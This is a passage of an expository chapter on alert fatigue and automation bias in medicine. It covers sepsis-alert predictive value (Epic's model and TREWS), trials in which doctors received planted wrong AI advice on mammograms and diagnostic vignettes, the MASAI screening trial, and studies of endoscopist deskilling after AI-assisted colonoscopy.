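Drew and colleagues counted alarms and checked whether they were true. Their figures show why a nurse might stop responding, but they do not measure how often nurses failed to respond to a real arrhythmia or how many patients were harmed as a result.

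### Why most alerts are false

Three quantities determine an alarm's positive predictive value. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who trigger the alarm. Specificity is the share of people without the condition who don't trigger it. Prevalence is the share of monitored people who have the condition.

Suppose that a hospital monitors N patients and that the prevalence is p. Then Np patients have the condition, and an alarm with sensitivity s goes off for Nps of them. The other N(1 − p) patients do not have it. If the specificity is q, the alarm goes off for a share 1 − q of these, which makes N(1 − p)(1 − q) false alarms. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives the positive predictive value (PPV). N cancels, leaving

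PPV = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − q)].

Hospitals want early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4 per cent increase in mortality. Many American hospitals use a model from Epic Systems, which also supplied UCSF's records software. The model calculates a sepsis risk score for each patient and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold.

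Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of this model on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. To compare the sites fairly, they set the alert threshold at each one so that sensitivity was 60 per cent. At the University of Michigan, 4.1 per cent of the patients they analysed developed sepsis, and the specificity was 83 per cent. Out of 1,000 patients there, the alert would go off for about 25 of the 41 with sepsis and 163 of the 959 without it. Only 13 per cent of the 188 patients who triggered an alert would therefore have sepsis.

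The formula also shows that when a condition is rare, cutting false alarms does much more to make an alert credible than catching more cases. If the model caught every case at Michigan without any more false alarms, the positive predictive value would rise only from 13 to 20 per cent, because the 163 false alarms would remain. If specificity rose to 96 per cent instead, with sensitivity unchanged, the positive predictive value would reach 39 per cent.

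| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Specificity | PPV per patient | Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 83% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 88% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 94% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 96% | 20% | 21 |

MetroHealth had a third of Oregon's false-alarm rate, but an alert there was less likely to be correct because sepsis was less than a third as common. Staff who answer alerts at MetroHealth could reasonably think their software is worse than Oregon's, even though it is better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it.

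The last column is closer to what staff experience. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can pass the threshold repeatedly. The positive predictive value per patient is the share of patients with at least one alert who went on to develop sepsis during their stay. But a nurse who gets an alert wants to know whether the patient will become septic soon. Of the scores above the threshold, 3 to 5 per cent correctly predicted sepsis in the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) notes that many researchers evaluate such models only by patient, which tends to make the alerts seem more reliable than they do to staff on the ward.

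### Epic's sepsis model and TREWS

The first version of Epic's model was much worse. Hundreds of hospitals were using it when Wong and other researchers published an external validation in 2021, a test run by people who had not built the model, using data from patients that had not been used to train it. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, reports that the model had a sensitivity of 33 per cent and a positive predictive value of 12 per cent in that test. This means it missed about two in three patients with sepsis, and about seven in eight of its alerts were false.

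Some of the model's apparent success also came from doctors' own judgments. Its first version used antibiotic orders as an input, and doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model's score for picking out high-risk patients fell from 87 per cent to 63 per cent when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53 per cent when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. If this is the usual measure of how well a model ranks patients, on which guessing scores 50 per cent, the model added almost nothing to what doctors already knew. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13 per cent of its alerts in 2023. That may have been sensible given how little the alerts added, and the paper attributes the figure to workload as well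 as to the model's failures.

Epic released the second version in 2022, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on the same visits, with both set to 60 per cent sensitivity. The first version's positive predictive value ranged from 7 to 14 per cent across the four sites, and the second's from 13 to 26 per cent. Staff would face roughly three to seven false alarms for each true one, instead of six to thirteen. The second version's performance fell only slightly when the researchers counted just the warnings that came before doctors had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. Its true warnings typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such order, depending on the site.

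These figures may be somewhat generous. The researchers identified sepsis from the records partly by whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was small, since the hospitals had already been using the older alerts and the recorded rate of sepsis did not change. They also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable at that point. This removed 30 per cent of the septic patients at Michigan. The study did not test whether the alerts saved lives. As of August 2025, Epic said that 731 hospitals were using the second version and that more than 100 organisations were still on the first.

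Clinicians responded very differently to the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive-care doctors. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS produced 31,591 alerts in 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89 per cent of these alerts, and did so within three hours for 73 per cent. The system flagged 82 per cent of sepsis cases, and 38 per cent of the evaluated alerts proved to be sepsis.

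One design choice probably explains part of the difference. After hearing from clinicians, the developers made TREWS wait for some sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. This raises the prevalence in the formula, because the alert now applies only to patients who are already sicker than average, but it also makes the warning come later. The 38 per cent is not directly comparable with Epic's figures, because the hospitals, the patients and the method of confirming sepsis all differed.

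The evidence that TREWS saved lives is encouraging but not conclusive. The 2025 review describes a study of more than 590,000 encounters in which in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. But clinicians were not randomly assigned to respond quickly or slowly. A ward too busy to answer an alert within three hours may also be slow to provide other care, so the alert may not account for the whole difference.

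*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19 per cent lower where hospitals had a sepsis alert (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 29 per cent). Admissions to intensive care did not clearly change. The lower risk of death is again only an association, and hospitals that install an alert often improve their sepsis care in other ways at the same time. Still, the finding suggests that an alert can be worth having even if most of its warnings are false, provided that staff keep responding to them.

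### Remedies for alert fatigue

Seegert describes how a dangerous overdose and a trivial discrepancy produced similar warnings at UCSF. Ranking alerts by severity addresses this fault, and cockpit designers rank their warnings too. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) gives results from a hospital with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 97 per cent of the prescriptions they concerned, warnings 54 per cent and reminders 1 per cent.

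These figures do not prove that doctors paid more attention to the mandatory alerts, which, as their name suggests, may have been hard to get past. The three levels also covered different kinds of mistake. Reminders made up 42 per cent of the hospital's alerts but accounted for only 517 of the 40,877 prescriptions that the system stopped. By that count, the hospital could drop all its reminders and lose about 1 per cent of the interceptions. The study counted stopped prescriptions, not injured patients, so it does not show how serious the mistakes in those 517 were.

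Wachter would go further and have hospitals review their alerts one by one, deleting any that people click out of every time. The medical centre with 48 alerts per admission withdrew its system and redesigned it with stricter criteria, which cut alerts by 75 per cent and made clinicians more willing to accept them. If the redesign kept all the significant alerts, about one in three would now be significant, compared with one in twelve before. The December review reports no effect on patient harm.

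Deleting alerts because of their override rate alone is risky. Doctors at UCSF may well have dismissed nearly every dosing alert they saw, and Wachter's rule would then have deleted the only type of alert that identified the overdose. It would be safer to keep the dosing alert but raise its threshold, so that it appears for a dose many times too large but not for one slightly above the usual range. A high override rate is a better reason to inspect an alert than to delete it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) gives examples of what an inspection can find. One alert asked nurses to arrange a suicide assessment because of old diagnoses in the patient's record, whatever the reason for the current admission, and gave them no way to do so from the alert. Another, meant for doctors admitting patients, appeared when an outpatient doctor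 merely opened the record.

Staff can adjust a bedside monitor's alarm limits to suit the patient. By default, UCSF's intensive-care monitors sounded an alarm when a patient's heart rate fell below 50 beats a minute or rose above 130, and 337 of the 461 patients set off heart-rate alarms. A fit patient with a resting pulse of 48 would set off the alarm all night, and a nurse could stop that by lowering the limit to 42. But wider limits also delay the alarm when a patient deteriorates. The UCSF records show what happened under existing practice, so they cannot show how many alarms hospitals can safely remove this way.

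Monitors could also compare one signal with another. Wachter gives the example of a child whose toothbrushing makes the monitor register a heart rate of 200 while his blood pressure stays the same, which would be physiologically impossible if his heart were beating that fast. A monitor that checked both signals would not sound an alarm. Unlike widening the alarm limits, this removes false alarms without delaying true ones, as long as the second signal is reliable.

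Hospitals can also reduce repeated alerts. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that silenced further sepsis alerts for eight hours after the first one for the same patient. The rule greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were false. Staff would be interrupted less often but would have no more reason to trust each alert. They might also miss a patient's decline if a nurse had dismissed the first alert too quickly.

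Hospitals could also have someone screen the alerts before they interrupt the doctor. Wong and colleagues suggest team meetings or a bedside check by a nurse to separate true sepsis alerts from false ones, but they did not test either. The screeners would see the same false alarms as everyone else, at 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis within 12 hours. They could do better only because they would have time to look at each patient and no competing work. Parasuraman and colleagues' participants monitored well under that condition. UCSF's pharmacists already provided a second check on prescriptions, but they received more than five times as many alerts as its doctors, and the pharmacist who saw the overdose alert clicked out of it just as the resident had.

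## Doctors who are given wrong advice by AI

Doctors who use AI to read scans or suggest diagnoses may accept wrong advice, the opposite of the error at UCSF, where staff dismissed correct warnings. This is hard to study with ordinary patients because it can take months to learn which advice was wrong. So researchers have planted errors in the advice and measured how much worse doctors did.

### Mammograms with planted errors

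Radiologists in breast screening read hundreds of X-ray images a week. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* points out that most show no sign of cancer. Computer-aided detection, an earlier generation of software, was meant to help radiologists find the few that do. Several studies showed that it could make them perform worse, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). A senior radiologist who advised on *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* said that many colleagues had had bad experiences with such software and might distrust newer AI as a result.

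Any distrust of AI that radiologists felt in the best-known experiment did little to protect them from wrong advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, where a higher category broadly means a stronger suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

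| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct over all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

(The last column combines the other two in the proportion of 28 right suggestions to 12 wrong ones.)

The suggestions were right for 70 per cent of those 40 mammograms, so inexperienced readers would have scored better by copying every suggestion. They did very badly when the suggestion was wrong, but they also chose the wrong category for a fifth of the mammograms where it was right.

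Experience helped more than Parasuraman and Manzey's review would suggest. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced readers, who according to RSNA averaged more than 15 years in the job, were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced readers. Inexperienced readers were also more easily influenced to choose a category that was too high, which in practice could send healthy women for further tests. But even the most experienced group's accuracy was 37 percentage points lower when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right.

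In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. Thirty readings by a handful of people are not enough to show that wrong advice doesn't affect experts, and the mammography result suggests that it does.

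Every mammogram in the 2023 experiment came with a suggestion, so we don't know how well the readers would have done alone. The gap between 80 and 20 per cent combines any benefit from right suggestions with any harm from wrong ones. This makes it hard to say how much of the gap is automation bias, which occurs only when the person had contrary evidence they could have used. The mammogram itself was that evidence, but an inexperienced reader might have graded some of the harder ones wrongly even without a suggestion.

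A smaller study did compare the same readers with and without AI. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations both ways, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning. When the AI had missed the cancer, their median sensitivity was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it.

The extra misses with the AI were omission errors. The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes and, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report in the radiology trade publication AuntMinnie, the readers looked less often and for less time at the cases where the AI had missed a cancer. This fits the attention account of complacency, and it measures checking directly, which the older experiments did not do. However, the researchers deliberately chose many cases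 on which the AI was wrong, so we cannot use the figures to estimate how many cancers a screening programme would miss.

People may also defer to any confident adviser, human or machine. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled for some as an AI's and for others as a human expert's. Accuracy fell by a similar amount in both groups. Replacing the AI's opinion with a colleague's might therefore not solve the problem, although one colleague's mistakes reach fewer patients than those of software installed in hundreds of hospitals.

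### Biased predictions and explanations

In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians in 13 American states vignettes (written descriptions) of nine patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. According to HealthDay News, two of the vignettes came without AI, to measure the clinicians' accuracy on their own. Six came with a prediction from either a standard AI model or a systematically biased one.

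Clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 points above their unaided baseline when they saw the standard model's predictions with explanations, and fell 11.3 points below it when they saw biased predictions. The harm from a biased prediction was about two and a half times the benefit of a standard one. If every misdiagnosis did equal harm, the predictions would do a hospital's patients more harm than good once more than about 28 per cent of them were biased.

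The study mainly tested whether explanations help. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians received explanations with the predictions and 231 did not. The explanations did not undo the harm done by the biased model, though they might have been expected to show doctors that it had reached its answers for bad reasons.

Other research has mostly found the same. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies from medicine and other fields in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. They concluded that explanations may make users more willing to accept a system but often don't make them more accurate or reduce automation bias. Some explanations may strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

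One reason, according to Sánchez, is that many explanations are computed by a separate method after the prediction and only approximate the model's own calculation, so a sensible explanation can accompany a bad answer. Checking an explanation also takes time and knowledge, and a doctor in a hurry may be reassured just because there is one. Romeo and Conti recommend designing explanations that prompt users to verify the answer independently, because people who put more effort into verification were less complacent about wrong recommendations.

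### Planted errors in a chatbot's answers

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors practising in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them were given the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. NEJM Clinician, a service linked to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports that about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

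Doctors given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and those given the altered ones scored 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group chose the right leading diagnosis in 90.5 per cent of cases and the second in 76.1 per cent. If these averages cover all six vignettes and the groups did equally well on the three without errors, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the other three. The drop was probably larger among the doctors who read the wrong recommendations.

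The course clearly did not fully protect the doctors from ChatGPT's errors. It may still have helped, because, as Sánchez points out, the trial included no untrained doctors for comparison. Skitka's students made about a third fewer commission errors after someone explained such errors to them, and the course may have had a similar partial effect. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether the doctors who were given wrong advice did worse than they would have alone.

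Another difficulty with training is that people may not know when a machine has misled them. *Automation complacency* (Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which AI improved clinicians' overall accuracy, but nearly half of their remaining errors were associated with its misleading effect. In interviews, all the clinicians denied that it had misled them. Doctors who take a course on automation bias may well conclude that it applies to their colleagues and not to themselves. The experimenters reported that suppressing the AI's output reduced errors, but a hospital can do this selectively only if it can tell which output to suppress.

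*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a more promising remedy in a trial much like that of Qazi and colleagues. Seventy-two doctors with AI training diagnosed six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of them. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

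That is about half the loss in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and are not closely comparable. Doctors were shown the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so we can't tell which helped. The light seems more likely to have helped, because it showed which cases to doubt, whereas the benchmark figure was the same for every case. RSNA reports that Dratsch had suggested something similar for mammography, where the system could show the probability of each output.

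The test may have made the traffic light look better than it is. The researchers inserted the errors deliberately, so the other three models had no particular reason to make the same ones. When a chatbot makes a mistake of its own about an unusual case, other chatbots trained on much the same medical text may make the same mistake, and the light would then be green. A doctor who had come to rely on the light would have less reason than before to examine the case herself. A fairer test would use errors that chatbots make on their own.

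### Correct advice that doctors do not use

Doctors can also err by paying too little attention to an AI. A joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, calls rejecting a machine's advice "algorithmic aversion" and treats it as the opposite of automation bias.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes. One group had the usual medical references, and the other also had GPT-4. The researchers planted no errors. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the physicians with GPT-4 averaged 519 seconds per case and the others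 565, a difference that could also be chance.

The trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little, so it does not show that they ignored good advice. Goh and colleagues suggested that some dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, and that some did not know how to question GPT-4 effectively and so may never have seen the answer that scored 92 per cent. Physicians need a reason to trust the right answer if they are rejecting it, and a better way of putting the case to the chatbot if they never receive it.

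Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, therefore built a better way, using the same vignettes and scoring. They gave GPT-4 detailed standing instructions to analyse each case, set its conclusions beside the doctor's, point out where the two disagreed and comment on each diagnosis. Seventy physicians took part. Average scores were 75 per cent with conventional references and 82 or 85 per cent with the AI, depending on whether the physician or the AI went first. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent. (The paper's summary gives 90 per cent, which is the median.)

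The physicians closed most of the gap, so at least part of the problem in the earlier trial was probably how physicians used GPT-4. Everett and colleagues credit their design for the improvement, but greater familiarity with chatbots may also have helped, since 32 per cent of participants in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with about 8 per cent in theirs. On average, the physicians still did no better than the AI alone, at least on written cases in which somebody else had already taken the history, examined the patient and chosen what to report.

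### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

An obvious remedy for automation bias is to have doctors record their own answer before they see the AI's. In a trial by Everett and colleagues, 27 physicians could see the AI's analysis from the start, while 43 wrote down their own answers before seeing it and then decided whether to revise them.

Physicians who saw the AI's analysis from the start scored 3 points higher overall than those who decided before seeing it, though the difference could be chance (95 per cent confidence interval from 1.7 points lower to 7.6 higher). They scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, and this difference was statistically significant.

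This is weaker evidence against having physicians decide first than it looks. The AI was usually right and the researchers planted no errors, so physicians who relied on it would usually do better. Deciding first should help when the AI is wrong, but the trial did not test that separately. There was still some sign of harm from the AI. Among the physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis, but fell in 12. Eleven of the 12 drops were of a single point on a four-point scale, and the trial could not show whether such a drop would have hurt a patient.

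The procedure also made the AI's opinion less useful, because physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chatbot along with the case, and the chatbot tended to agree with them. In a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the physician had gone first, compared with 3 per cent when the AI had gone first. Telling it to disregard the physician's answers did not always work. A better procedure would have the AI analyse the case without seeing the physician's answer, and show her its analysis only after she had given her own.

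*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score passed a threshold, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The researchers found this superior to conventional reading. The AI could not make the radiologists less careful about a particular image, because they did not know its result. But a programme that keeps both radiologists and adds meetings does not save the labour that many hospitals want AI to save.

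### The MASAI screening trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, in Sweden's public screening programme, used AI to try to save that labour. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The software also gave the radiologists decision support as they read, so it could influence their judgment, which ScreenTrustCAD prevented.

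The researchers randomised nearly 106,000 women to one method or the other. Sánchez brings together the results from the trial's separate reports:

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent, and they found 29 per cent more cancers. In an early analysis of about 80,000 women, the false-positive rate was 1.5 per cent in both groups.

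*Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* defines an interval cancer as one that doctors detect after a clear screening result but before the next scheduled appointment. Some interval cancers were invisible at screening, and others were visible but the readers missed them. The rate is therefore a good check for omission errors. If radiologists had paid too little attention to mammograms with low scores, the AI group should have had more interval cancers.

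The interval-cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the standard rate (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This makes a large increase unlikely but does not establish a decrease. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, describes the result as a 12 per cent reduction but also reports that it was not statistically significant.

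The improvement in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which appear before the next screening. For the AI group, this is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5 per cent. Finding more cancers at screening raises this figure even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Leaving chance aside, the other 1.2 would either have come to light later or never have troubled the woman. Finding a cancer that would never have troubled her is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment.

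The expert panel thinks earlier detection is the likelier explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Their invasiveness supports this view, but their size does not settle it, since a cancer that was never going to grow would also be small. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

### Why the experiments and the trial can both be right

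The planted-error experiments measured the effect of wrong advice, while the MASAI trial measured the combined effect of all the advice, most of which was presumably right. Radiologists can therefore follow wrong advice far too readily and still find more cancers overall.

Suppose that an AI misses a share m of the cancers, and that its silence lowers the readers' detection of those cancers by L. On the cancers it does mark, it raises their detection by G. The readers find more cancers with the AI than without it if

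(1 − m)G > mL.

In the eye-tracking study, L was 32 points, the fall from 71 to 39 per cent. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the software version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87 per cent of the cancers that screening had detected, so m is 13 per cent. With these values, the AI increases overall detection if it raises detection of the cancers it marks by more than about 5 points. If it missed 30 per cent, the proportion of wrong suggestions that Dratsch and colleagues planted, it would have to raise detection of the rest by more than about 14 points. The same habit in the same readers can therefore accompany a rise or a fall in overall detection, depending on how often the AI is wrong.

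These figures are only illustrative. The estimate of L comes from ten readers on specially chosen cases, and a mammogram with a score of 9 is not the same as one on which the AI detected nothing. Errors are also rarer in practice than in the experiments, and the rarity effect may make each one harder to catch.

Evidence from real patients on how often doctors accept a particular wrong answer is scarce. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians accepted the computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and in 10 per cent patients were exposed to the risks of drugs they didn't need. The clinicians still rejected more of the wrong diagnoses than the mammography experiment would predict.

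MASAI's procedure also protected against wrongly high scores, because two radiologists looked at any mammogram that the software gave the top score, whereas each reader in the experiment faced the wrong suggestion alone. The advice may also have been easier to check. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it points to a spot that the doctor can quickly inspect, and less when it offers a whole diagnosis that takes as much reasoning to check as to reach. This would explain why AI helped the Swedish radiologists but not the physicians who had GPT-4 in 2024. No trial has tested this hypothesis directly, and it does not fit every result, since the physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues benefited from whole diagnoses.

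The procedure gave less protection when a cancer had a low score. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that sorting mammograms by risk may unconsciously change how suspicious a radiologist has to be before she flags one. Cancers are more common than usual among the top scores, which should keep radiologists alert. Among the low scores, they are even rarer than in ordinary screening, and only one radiologist reads each mammogram. MASAI's interval-cancer rate suggests that there were few extra misses among the low scores, but the rate covers every woman in the group, so fewer misses among the high scores could have offset them. A screening programme could check for this by having a second radiologist read a random sample of the low-scoring mammograms without seeing the scores.

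## Whether endoscopists lose skill after using AI

The doctors in these experiments made their errors while they could see the AI's advice, but using AI may also make doctors worse when they work without it. Most of the direct evidence for this comes from colonoscopy. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics found that experienced endoscopists working without AI detected fewer growths after their clinics introduced it than before. Studies from Norway and Japan have found no such decline, but they cannot rule out a moderate one.

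### What the software does and how clinics measure detection

In a colonoscopy, the doctor pushes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly pulling the tube back. The doctor looks for polyps, which are growths on the lining, and especially for adenomas, the kind that can turn into cancer.

Computer-aided detection software analyses the camera's video in real time and marks suspected polyps, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis*. It typically draws a box on the screen, sometimes with a sound, and the doctor decides whether the box contains a polyp. The software can only mark what the camera shows, so it doesn't help the doctor bring polyps into view. The colon's lining lies in folds, and *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*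 points out that detection still depends on the doctor exposing enough of it.

Nobody knows how many adenomas a doctor has missed, so clinics use the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with a high rate are less likely to die of bowel cancer after a colonoscopy. The rate also depends on who the patients are. In the Polish study, doctors found an adenoma in 36 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and in 15 per cent of younger ones, so a clinic's rate can fall just because it sees younger patients.

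Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients when they used AI and 36.7 per cent when they did not. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, many of the extra adenomas found with AI are tiny, and no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

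### The Polish study

The four Polish clinics were taking part in a trial that, from late 2021, switched the AI on or off according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The study left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

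Before AI was introduced, the endoscopists found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. After it was introduced, they found one in 145 of 648 patients examined without it, or 22.4 per cent. After adjustment for patients' age and sex and for differences between doctors, the odds of detection (the number of patients with a detected adenoma divided by the number without one) were about 31 per cent lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

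The study had no control group of clinics that did not use AI in the same months, and the clinics' work changed in other ways. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. The clinics used the freed capacity to see patients on their waiting lists, and diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, 734 of them with AI. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, a collection of comments for journalists, the AI researcher Venet Osmani suggested that the heavier workload might explain the decline. But the colonoscopy figures exclude the screening procedures that had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less.

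A change in the patients is harder to rule out. The later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but was slightly younger. Adjusting for sex and age hardly changed the odds ratio, which was 0.70 without adjustment. But the researchers could not fully adjust for why patients had a colonoscopy, because they did not know the reason in 37 per cent of cases. Zhou thinks differences between patients probably still explain some of the decline. She also points out that the study did not record withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the colonoscope.

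The colonoscopies performed with AI give another reason for doubt. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, no better than their rate without it a few months earlier. Perhaps their own detection had fallen too far for the AI to make up the difference, or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the rate both with and without AI.

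Advanced adenomas are larger or look more dangerous under the microscope. Doctors found 0.062 of them per unaided colonoscopy before they began using AI and 0.063 after. This is slight evidence against the idea that the later patients were healthier, because healthier patients should have had fewer advanced adenomas too. Doctors who were looking less carefully, on the other hand, might miss mainly small growths. But doctors found few advanced adenomas in either period, and the confidence interval includes a rise or fall of about half.

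The decline was also uneven. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. The two clinics with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The overall result therefore depends heavily on five doctors whose initial rates may have been unusually high by chance.

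### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor aimed to perform at least 100 without AI, then 100 with it, then 100 without it again. Before the trial, six had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies and the other seven between 100 and 1,000.

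The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Norway's national registry uses this measure because it does not require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma. The rates below are therefore not directly comparable between the two countries.

| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after introduction (Poland) or removal (Norway) |
|---|---|---|---|
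| Poland, 19 experienced endoscopists (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced endoscopists (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
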